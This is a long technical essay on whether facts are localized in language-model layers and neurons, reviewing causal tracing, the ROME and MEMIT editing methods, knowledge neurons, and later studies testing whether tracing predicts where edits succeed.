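Retellings often leave out Meng and colleagues' further proposal that no layer in the middle range has a special role and that a given fact "could be equivalently stored" in any of them. They drew on another team's finding that swapping adjacent layers of the language model BERT barely changed its behaviour. They "hypothesize" this in the first version of the paper and "conjecture" it in the published version.

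A sentence such as "GPT-2 XL keeps the Space Needle's location in layer 17" therefore goes well beyond the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also about where a fact could be stored, not where training stored it.

### Rank-one model editing

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write new facts into a single MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the matrix W₂ as a store that returns a value when it receives a key. A key in ROME is a whole pattern of neuron activity, whereas Geva and colleagues assigned a separate memory to each neuron.

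Suppose the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME first finds a key, k\*, by running the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the activity that enters W₂ at the last subject token. It then searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it at that position. The search penalises any vector that changes how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", since the tower should not turn into a temple when it moves. Finally, ROME changes W₂ so that k\* produces v\*:

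new W₂ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W₂k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, based on 100,000 samples from Wikipedia, and is used to reduce the edit's effect on common keys. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, so the added term is (v\* − W₂k\*)k\*ᵀ, which doesn't change the output for a key at right angles to k\*. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

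For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues made every edit at layer 18, near the centre of the average MLP effect, instead of tracing each fact and editing the layer where its own effect was largest. This was consistent with their conjecture that any middle layer would work, but the headline results therefore did not test whether a given fact was stored in layer 18 before the edit.

They judged edits on a new set of false statements, CounterFact. An edit succeeds on the original wording if the new answer becomes more likely than the true one. It generalises if the same happens when the question is reworded, and it is specific if similar subjects, such as the Louvre, keep their true answers. The first version of the paper gives these results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

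| Method | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, reworded | True answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 88.6% | 74.1% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. The 99.9% has little bearing on storage, since the method chooses v\* because it produces the new answer. The other two measures are more informative, but they only show which answer is more likely. After a ROME edit, the new answer was on average 94 percentage points more probable than the true one on the original wording. On rewordings the average lead was 33 points, so the edit was much less robust than the success rates suggest.

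Meng and colleagues had reasons to see these edits as support for their hypothesis. On their account, the MLP layers at the last subject token supply a fact and the late attention layers only pass it along, so a change to those MLP layers should carry over to other questions about the subject, but a change to late attention should not. When they fine-tuned attention at layer 33, the edited model could usually recite the new statement but almost always failed on rewordings. They also tried ROME at different layers and positions, and it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where the traces had shown the largest MLP effects.

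The hypothesis could have failed this test, but there is another possible explanation for the result. The middle layers may be a good place to insert an answer that overrides the model's usual one, wherever the old fact came from. The match between tracing and editing was also based on averages, and Hase and colleagues later checked it fact by fact.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with one another as they accumulate. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that ROME worked well on GPT-J for ten facts but had begun to deteriorate by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads each over a range of layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the two methods have the same objective, except that ROME requires each new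 association to hold exactly while MEMIT allows small errors.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases with the original wording and 88.6% with rewordings. With ROME, both figures were about 50%. The share of similar subjects that kept their true answers fell from 83.5% to 73.7% after MEMIT's edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that this measure also declined continuously when MEMIT edited facts in GPT-J one at a time, up to 2,000 edits.

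MEMIT's success fits the idea that several layers contribute to recalling a fact. But ROME can write a fact into one layer and MEMIT can write it across six, so a successful edit with either method cannot show how the model stored the fact before. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) accurately describes such methods as "assuming the fact is represented in a localized manner". Its experiments, mostly on a small model trained on artificial facts arranged in rings, showed that edits can distort how a model represents entities that nobody meant to change.

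### The wording of the original claim

A later writer could support quite different summaries of Meng and colleagues' paper, depending on which part they had read.

| Part | What Meng and colleagues wrote |
|---|---|
| Abstract, first version | They "hypothesize" that two sets of neurons correspond to knowing a fact and saying a word, and later "confirm the distinction" |
| Abstract, published version | Their results "confirm an important role" for middle MLP layers in storing facts |
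| Body, after tracing | They "posit" the storage mechanism and "conjecture" that any middle layer could hold any fact |
| Body, after editing | They present tests at different layers as a way to "confirm" where the model has "stored" facts |
| Limitations, published version | ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, and they have not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge |

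The wording is more cautious in the body than in the published abstract, partly because the body presents the hypothesis before the editing results. Someone who quotes only "posit" understates how much support Meng and colleagues thought they had by the end. Even so, the abstract claims only "an important role", which is compatible with attention storing facts too and does not assign any fact to a layer. "Confirm" is harder to defend, given the other explanation for why the edits worked.

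The limitations section of the ROME paper covers what ROME can edit and which kinds of knowledge the experiments left out. This would help a survey author avoid writing "knowledge" where the paper tested simple facts about named subjects. But the section is little help in judging the storage claim, because it does not address whether tracing and editing can show storage. The appendix reports the negligible effect of single MLP layers and the exceptions to the last-token rule, but fewer people read it.

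Some strong verbs in later accounts come from the paper itself. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey, states that Meng and colleagues "revealed" two localized mechanisms. In their first abstract, Meng and colleagues wrote that their method "reveals" two sets of neurons, but they added "that we hypothesize" before explaining what the neurons do.

Meng and colleagues themselves present their hypothesis as a discovery on their project website. The first item under "we discovered two things" is that "factual associations can be localized along three dimensions", followed by the same module, layer range and token position that they posit in the paper. They are more careful in the next paragraph, reporting only that they "find evidence that knowledge retrieval occurs in MLP modules".

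## Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues averaged causal traces over many facts, then made all their edits in a layer near the peak. The argument for choosing a layer this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.
3. So causal tracing finds the best place to change a fact.

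The idea that locating a fact tells you where to edit it sounds like common sense, and researchers still build editing methods on it. *Moir* (2026) traced six models, edited the consecutive layers with the largest total effect in each, and took some of the traces as a sign of "highly localized factual storage, favorable for precise editing". *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same idea to general rules. It traced formulas and descriptions of a rule in GPT-J to layers 2–4 and particular instances of the rule to layers 13–15, so its method edits the two groups of layers separately.

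### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results agreed when averaged across facts, but averages can agree even if the two are unrelated for individual facts. If tracing a fact shows where to edit it, a fact that traces to layer 18 should be easier to change at layer 18 than a fact that traces to layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023.

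They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. Many traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model, which is layers 4 to 9 if the first layer counts as 1. Some peaked in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and compared two numbers for each fact and layer. The tracing effect was the share of the probability lost to noise that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, at whichever token gave the highest value. The rewrite score was the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

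rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before it) / (1 − P(new answer) before it)

Both normally run from 0 to 1. If an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.98, the rewrite score is 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two numbers was −0.13. Edits there worked very slightly worse on facts that seemed to be stored there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression, which estimates how much of the variation in one quantity others can account for, gave the same answer:

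| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all of the variation must come from edits failing in the last layer. The 94.7% therefore does not mean that success depends on a careful choice among the other layers. Almost every edit outside the last layer worked, which also left little for tracing to predict.

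A link with tracing could have shown up more easily in other measures of success, but it did not. On reworded questions, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues averaged their scores for the original wording, rewordings and similar subjects, the relation with tracing was slightly negative at most layers. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of questions, with a wider tracing window, and with ablation instead of causal tracing.

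They also considered whether tracing failed because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. For 74 of the 652 facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Even for these, the tracing effect explained only another 0.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

There may be no single best layer to edit. Later layers mostly did better than early ones on a rough measure of how much an edit disturbs what the model writes about the subject in general. The pattern was reversed for the other scores.

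### Five versions of the editing task

Causal tracing takes a noisy prompt and recovers a true answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to an ordinary prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. They tried each variant with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five adjacent layers.

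| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

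Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising row, because knowing where a fact is ought to help someone suppress it.

Tracing results had some link to editing success only in fact forcing, and mainly with fine-tuning. Fact forcing is the task most like tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and aim to recover the true answer. The tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variation in editing success on this task, but the choice of layer already explained most of that. Hase and colleagues found that even here it was better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. They also acknowledge that fact forcing has little practical use, because nobody needs a model to answer questions about a subject hidden by noise.

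Hase and colleagues conclude that edit success is "essentially unrelated to where factual information is stored", as causal tracing measures it. This conclusion is narrower than some later accounts of the paper suggest. They call causal tracing "a reasonable localization method" and write that their result "does not mean that localization insights from Causal Tracing have been useless". They credit it with helping to reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and note that ROME works better on average when it edits at that token. They also limit the result to short English prompts about simple facts, two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and the methods they tried.

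### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit at layer 6 can change the answer even when the fact traces to layer 18, which is puzzling. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edit overrides the original fact. One layer can add enough of "Sweden" to the running total to outweigh the "Spain" that other layers supply, whether those layers come before or after it. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

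A small example fits this explanation. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for exploring edits, to look at which words GPT-2 XL favours after each layer as it completes "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 gave Musk a German birthplace, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one.

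It is unclear why an edit can override a fact from so many different layers. Hase and colleagues point out that transformers work badly if their layers are swapped arbitrarily, so it should matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues cited evidence that transformers tolerate swaps, but it covers only adjacent layers. Their conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact would explain why individual traces don't show which middle layer to edit, but not why ROME also succeeds in layer 1 or layer 25.

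### Three kinds of localization

Part of the trouble is that "localized" can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

- **Representational localization:** someone can read the information out of a small part of the model. A probe can show this.
- **Causal localization:** changing the activity of a small part changes how the model answers. Patching or ablation can show this.
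- **Editable localization:** changing the weights in a small part changes the fact and leaves other facts alone. Showing that the part is special also requires making the same kind of edit elsewhere and finding that it works less well.

Causal tracing provides evidence of causal localization, but the argument's conclusion, that tracing finds the best place to edit, is about editable localization. The word "stores" connects the two, and the argument works only if "stores" means the same thing in both premises.

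The argument assumes that tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and that this is the best place to change the fact. "Where a model stores a fact" can mean two things, and neither makes both premises true. If it means the place with the largest tracing effect, tracing finds it by definition, but it is not the best place to change the fact for the models and edits that Hase and colleagues tested. If it means the weights that hold the fact, those may be the best weights to change, but tracing does not show which weights they are, because the activity it restores could have come from weights in earlier layers.

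Hase and colleagues use both meanings. In their introduction, they treat the traced layers as the place where facts are stored, and say that the assumption that one should edit there "turns out to be false". In their discussion, they say that tracing shows where a model's representations carry information, which is a different question from where to intervene. The second view seems better. If it is right, their experiments don't show whether editing the weights that hold a fact would work best, because nobody had established which weights those were.

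### Reasoning from edits back to locations

Many researchers also use the argument in reverse. They edit a part of a model that seems responsible for some behaviour and take the resulting change as confirmation that they found the right part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness instead of single facts.

Wang and Veitch started from an existing technique called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each of a model's attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), picks the 16 heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones, and adds a vector to each chosen head's output while the model runs. They applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Editing the 16 chosen heads made the model's answers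 more truthful, while editing 16 random heads the same way often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

But the comparison was biased against the random heads, because the technique uses the same activity to choose the heads and to construct the vectors. A head with a poor probe may therefore also get a poor vector. To correct for this, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training it directly to favour true answers over false ones. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as one spread across every head in the model, but the best edits at random sets of 16 heads were often just as good.

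They then edited 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched the edit to the whole model, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy. Someone who had tested only one of the five might have claimed to have found a truthfulness head.

The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. The heads may therefore have some connection with truthfulness that doesn't show up in free-form answers, although Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence of localization.

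Wang and Veitch's result covers one behaviour in one model, so it does not show that nothing in a language model is localized. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a successful edit, by itself, makes a location special. It also limits what we can conclude from Meng and colleagues' editing results. ROME worked best where their traces were strongest, but Wang and Veitch found a similar difference between locations that vanished once they used better edits. Nobody can tell from ROME's results alone whether the weaker locations were worse places to edit or just less suited to ROME.

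### Tests from 2026

If a fact has one location, rewording the prompt should not change that location. Benz and colleagues traced three sentences about the Eiffel Tower that GPT-2 XL completed with "Paris", and the traces pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Two sentences about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. Benz and colleagues chose these few examples to demonstrate a tool, and the wordings are not perfect paraphrases. For instance, "the most iconic structure in" could also be completed with "France". Still, the examples suggest that one trace of one sentence is a poor reason to pick a particular layer. All five layers lie in the band where Meng and colleagues' averages were high, so the examples are consistent with the view that tracing can identify a region of layers.

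*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested whether tracing shows where to edit in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. It compared average tracing effects with average edit success across overlapping groups of four layers. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was .98 in LLaDA and .33 in Dream. In Dream, edits kept working well in later layers, after the tracing effects had faded. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation.

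The .98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it comes from comparing layers, not facts. Average traces can rank layers very well in one model, but the .33 shows that they cannot be relied on to do so in another. In practice, the editing experiments used layers chosen by trial edits on 500 facts.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines mathematics rather than facts, and steering rather than weight editing. Language models sometimes write a single wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one misplaced minus. Agarwal and colleagues studied such errors in five models and on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. For each error, they found the layer at which the model leaned most strongly towards the sign it wrote.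 In all ten combinations of model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the model's layers for 70–100% of errors.

Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "minus" direction from the activity at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. This changed between 4% and 93% of the wrongly written minus signs in cases they had set aside for testing. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across all their cases. Phi-4 had some of the most consistently late peaks, at 97% and 100% on the two tasks, yet steering changed only about 4% of its signs on either task. They had predicted that steering would have little effect on it. They attribute this to Phi-4 writing the sign redundantly across about 15 layers and favoring it by a much wider margin than the other models do.

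This is good evidence that a clear location does not guarantee control, but weaker evidence that location has no predictive value at all. The peaks were late in every model, so there was little variation in localization that could have predicted anything, and "the last quarter of the layers" is a loose localization. Changing a sign also did not always correct it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same intervention turned 95% of correctly written minus signs in the determinants into errors.

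*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that localization alone was a weak predictor of which steering interventions would work. The most useful predictions came from trying a small version of the intervention and seeing how the model responded.

### The case for localization

Tracing can still help in choosing where to edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that layers chosen by tracing beat randomly chosen ones. They also tried edits at every layer in three models and found that one well-chosen layer per model did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. With GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, edits at the single layer succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 100% when the layer was chosen separately for every fact. If the best layer depends mainly on the model, averaging traces over many facts is a sensible way to look for it, even though individual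 traces are uninformative.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports another case of agreement, in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text. Edits at traced layers did better than edits in the last three layers on four of five measures, though by less than half a point on three of those four. The last layers are a weak comparison, however, because ROME did so badly in GPT-J's last layer.

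Instead of tracing, Datta and colleagues chose which layers to edit with a method that needs less computation, based on how the loss responds to small changes in each layer's weights. Its overall scores for GPT-2 XL were about 2% higher on average than tracing's. The gap was much wider in some cases. On a set of biographical facts, edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded 68.9% of the time at the traced layer and 82.6% at the best single layer. Tracing could also take about as long as trying an edit at every layer, which removes much of the reason for using it.

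A more ambitious defence is that causal tracing looks for the wrong thing and a better localization method would help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that methods which only measure effects on a model's output tend to pick out the parts that extract an answer and put it into words. Many facts share these parts, and editing them can change what the model says while leaving the original information intact, so a differently worded question can still bring it out. The researchers instead searched for the MLP layers that look up the fact, which they do by adding information about the subject for later parts of the model to use.

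Guo and colleagues used two methods to find the lookup layers. For a set of facts about which sport each athlete plays, they trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that directly push the model towards its answer, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They compared fine-tuning only the lookup layers with fine-tuning only parts chosen by tracing or at random, keeping the number of weights the same. Across Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, edits to the lookup layers held up best when questions were rewritten as multiple-choice. They were also harder to undo, since retraining the edited models on the true answers to half of the edited facts brought back less of the other half. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model, and sometimes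 worse.

This can be reconciled with the results of Hase and colleagues, because the two teams tested edits differently. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether the model gave the desired answer to a prompt, which an edit to almost any layer can achieve by overriding the old fact. Even their fact-erasure task only required the true answer to become unlikely. Guo and colleagues also checked whether the old answer could still be recovered, and the location of the edit seems to affect that. If they are right, the best place to change a fact may be where the model stores it, at least when the goal is to remove the old fact. The mistake would then have been to think that causal tracing finds that place.

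The evidence for this is still limited. Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers partly by hand and compared results over sets of 16 or 64 facts, or every athlete in one sport. The lookup layers' advantage could therefore come from choosing generally good layers for each model, as in the results of Datta and colleagues, rather than from locating particular facts. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the fact-by-fact comparison with lookup layers in place of traced ones, and count an edit as successful only if the old answer could no longer be recovered.

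## Knowledge neurons

Meng and colleagues assigned facts to a band of layers. In the earlier *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (preprint April 2021, published 2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues traced each fact to a handful of neurons. They called these knowledge neurons and described them as the neurons that "express" a fact. Many later writers describe them as the neurons that store it.

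Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a masked language model with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. They took facts from ParaRel, a dataset of 27,738 facts with about nine differently worded prompts for each. Every answer is a single word. A typical prompt would be "The capital of Ireland is ___", with the answer "Dublin".

### How the method picks neurons

The scores come from integrated gradients, a general technique for estimating how much each part of a network contributed to an output. For a given prompt, the researcher notes a neuron's normal value, w̄, then raises the neuron from zero to w̄ in small steps. At each step, the researcher measures the slope, which is how fast the probability of the right answer changes as the neuron's value changes. The score is w̄ times the average slope:

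score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα ≈ w̄ × (average of P′ over the steps)

Here P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value w, and P′ is the slope of P.

Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on the prompt about Ireland. The slopes for "Dublin" are 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 at values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Multiplying the average slope, 0.10, by 2 gives a score of 0.20. Using the slope at the normal value alone would have given 0.10, because the neuron's effect has started to level off by then.

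Adding up a slope gives the total change, so the score as defined here equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if this one neuron were set to zero. A high score means that the neuron contributes to the answer on this prompt, but it does not show what the neuron's weights contain.

A neuron might also score highly because it responds to the wording of a prompt, such as the word "capital". Dai and colleagues treated such neurons as false positives and removed them by using different prompts for the same fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons with at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected on at least 70% of the prompts.

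However, they raised or lowered the 70% in steps of five points until between two and five neurons remained, so the small number of neurons per fact is partly a choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, report that at 70% the method finds an average of 0.17 neurons for facts about a person's field of work, so most of those facts had none, and 10.5 for facts about which instrument a musician plays. Even so, they summarise the original paper as having argued that facts "can be localised to a handful of 2-5 MLP neurons".

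### Suppressing, updating and erasing

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average. Doubling the neurons' values raised it by 31%. The same changes to a similar number of highly active neurons had almost no effect. These percentages are relative, so a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) overstates this effect by defining knowledge neurons as ones that, when suppressed, "prevent the model from expressing" a fact. The fall is also unsurprising, since the method selects neurons whose removal should lower the right answer's probability.

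A test on text from the web is more informative. When a text mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and the blank replaced the object, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485. When the text mentioned only the subject and the blank replaced a random word, the average was 0.019. The neurons therefore respond to more than the subject's name, even in sentences that weren't used to choose them. But a neuron that responds whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin" would show the same difference.

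Dai and colleagues also give examples in which both names appear but the sentence does not express the fact. The neurons for Kuwait's continent were highly active on "Kuwait is a country in Western Asia" and inactive on "This page displays all Asia Society content on Kuwait". This fits their view that the neurons respond to the fact itself, but it does not rule out the other explanation, because the second sentence's context makes "Asia" less predictable.

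They then tried to change ten facts from each relation (a type of fact, such as "capital of"). They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the output weights of about four neurons and added eight times the vector for the new one. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. With random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. Dai and colleagues reported only moderate side effects and presented the experiment as a proof of concept.

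In a second case study, the researchers tried to erase whole relations that often involve sensitive personal information. For each relation, they set to zero the output weights of the 20 neurons that were identified most often across its facts. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse. A perplexity of 28 means that the right answers had a typical probability of about 1 in 28.

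| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

Dai and colleagues call this "a promising way to erase undesired knowledge". The damage was fairly selective, but "erase" overstates it. After the edit, BERT still gave the right citizenship a typical probability of about 1 in 38, and it had hardly known the right birthplaces and occupations even before the edit. The experiment also removed neurons for a type of fact, so it does not show that one person's birthplace can be deleted without affecting everyone else's.

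The paper's wording became more cautious between versions. In the abstract from April 2021, Dai and colleagues wrote that the neurons' activity is "highly correlated" with the expression of facts and that "we can leverage" the neurons to edit them. In the later abstract, they wrote "positively correlated" and "we attempt to leverage", and called the studies "preliminary". This is the opposite of the drift towards certainty that Fleck described.

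### Expressing a fact and storing it

A neuron contributes to expressing a fact if changing its activity makes the model more or less likely to give the right answer. It stores all or part of the fact if its weights contain the link between the subject and the answer.

A neuron can affect whether a model produces a fact without storing that fact. Suppose attention has already brought information about Dublin to the blank, and a neuron in the last layer boosts the names of capital cities whenever the missing word should be one. Setting that neuron to zero would make "Dublin" less likely whatever the prompt's wording, and doubling it would make "Dublin" more likely. The neuron would count as a knowledge neuron for Ireland's capital, although its weights contain nothing about Ireland. It would probably count for France's capital too. Dai and colleagues knew that facts of the same type share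 neurons, and in the updating experiment they excluded any neuron shared by at least 10% of the relation's facts.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" hypothesizes that MLP layers store facts and that knowledge neurons express them. But it also introduces the neurons as part of a study of "how factual knowledge is stored", and their name suggests that the knowledge is in the neurons. Most of the neurons are in BERT's top layers, but this doesn't settle whether they store facts or express them. Those layers might store facts, but they also turn what the model has already worked out into a word.

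*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues that the neurons the attribution method identifies in the last layer of GPT-2 Small do not store facts. Balogh used the method to find the top 20 neurons in that layer for each of 20 prompts. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that the neurons steer the output in general ways, such as towards common function words, and compares them to highway signs rather than warehouses.

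The overlap between prompts is good evidence that a neuron can have a high score without holding a particular fact. The rise in probability is harder to interpret. Zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability, so either the 20 neurons interact when zeroed together or the list included some with negative scores. The result covers only one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

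### Neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues tested whether the method finds anything specific to facts by applying it to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method identified the same neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". It identified a second neuron for most nouns paired with "this" or "that", and never for "these" or "those".

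Niu and colleagues infer that the plural neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing it also made words such as "two" and "several" less likely, although the researchers had not used those words to find it. "Scattered" became less likely too. A plural noun usually follows "scattered", but grammar does not require one ("scattered rioting" is fine).

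Editing these neurons raised the probabilities of "this" and "that" to three or four times their former level and cut those of "these" and "those" by more than half. But the edits changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases, because its original preference was usually too strong for them to reverse. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another team's tests of knowledge-neuron edits in newer models. The edits succeeded on 47.9% of CounterFact statements in T5-XL but on only 1.7% in GPT-J.

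The grammar result shows that the method would find "knowledge neurons" for almost any regularity in a model's output, so finding them for a fact is weak evidence that facts are special. Neurons could still store facts, since a model could keep both facts and grammar in the same layers. The weak edits are evidence against a few neurons controlling an answer, but we would also expect them if a fact were spread over many neurons.

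Niu and colleagues also tested ROME in two ways that go beyond rewording the question. The first test was for symmetry. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The second test was for synonymy. An edit could make the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache while it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

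| Test | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit works on the original statement | 96–100% | 100% |
| Edit carries over to the reversed statement | 24–25% | 33–34% |
| Edit carries over to a synonym | 52% | 58% |

The symmetry test is harsh. Rome is still the capital of Italy after the edit, so "Italy" is not a wrong answer, and Meng and colleagues had said that ROME edits facts in only one direction. The synonym result is a bigger problem for ROME. Together, the results show that a successful edit can fall well short of giving a model a new belief.

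### The "Knowledge Neuron Thesis"

Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that the "Knowledge Neuron Thesis" is "at best, an oversimplification". They coined the name for the idea that models recall facts through their MLP weights, as a key-value memory would, and therefore store knowledge there. In their view, MLP layers store "token expression patterns", or tendencies to produce certain words in certain contexts. These patterns matter but do not amount to knowledge, and an account of how a model recalls facts must also include attention and how the layers work together.

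This verdict is partly about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues think that something which fails when a statement is reversed or a synonym is used should not be called knowledge. Someone with a looser standard could accept all their results and still say that MLP layers store associations between words. The title of Meng and colleagues' paper refers to "factual associations", which is closer to this weaker claim.

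Niu and colleagues attribute the knowledge neuron thesis to Dai and colleagues and to the papers that introduced ROME and MEMIT, but the label fits some of the papers behind it better than others. It fits Dai and colleagues' paper fairly well, except that Niu and colleagues leave out its hedges. For example, they write that Dai and colleagues "ambitiously claimed" that MLP layers store knowledge, but the paper offers this as a hypothesis. The label fits the ROME paper less well, because Meng and colleagues' hypothesis is about layers rather than individual neurons and gives attention a part in recall. Geva and colleagues' paper is only a forerunner, and Niu and colleagues endorse its finding that neurons respond to patterns in text.

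Niu and colleagues explain most of these differences in the body of their paper, and they test knowledge neurons and ROME separately. A single name is reasonable for an assumption that the papers share, but with it readers can easily mistake the weak effects of editing a few neurons for evidence against Meng and colleagues' claim about layers.

### Neurons that change with the question

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, accept much of the thesis but question one of its assumptions. (They also cite Niu and colleagues' critique among the sources of the thesis, although they describe it correctly later on.) If a fact has its own neurons, different wordings of the same question should lead to the same ones. Dai and colleagues' filter hides any disagreement, because it discards neurons that come up for only a few wordings. Chen and colleagues instead found the neurons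 for each wording separately and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

If three wordings lead to neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {5}, only neuron 3 appears more than once, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Chen and colleagues set a threshold and called facts that scored below it inconsistent. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three versions of the attribution method, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b.

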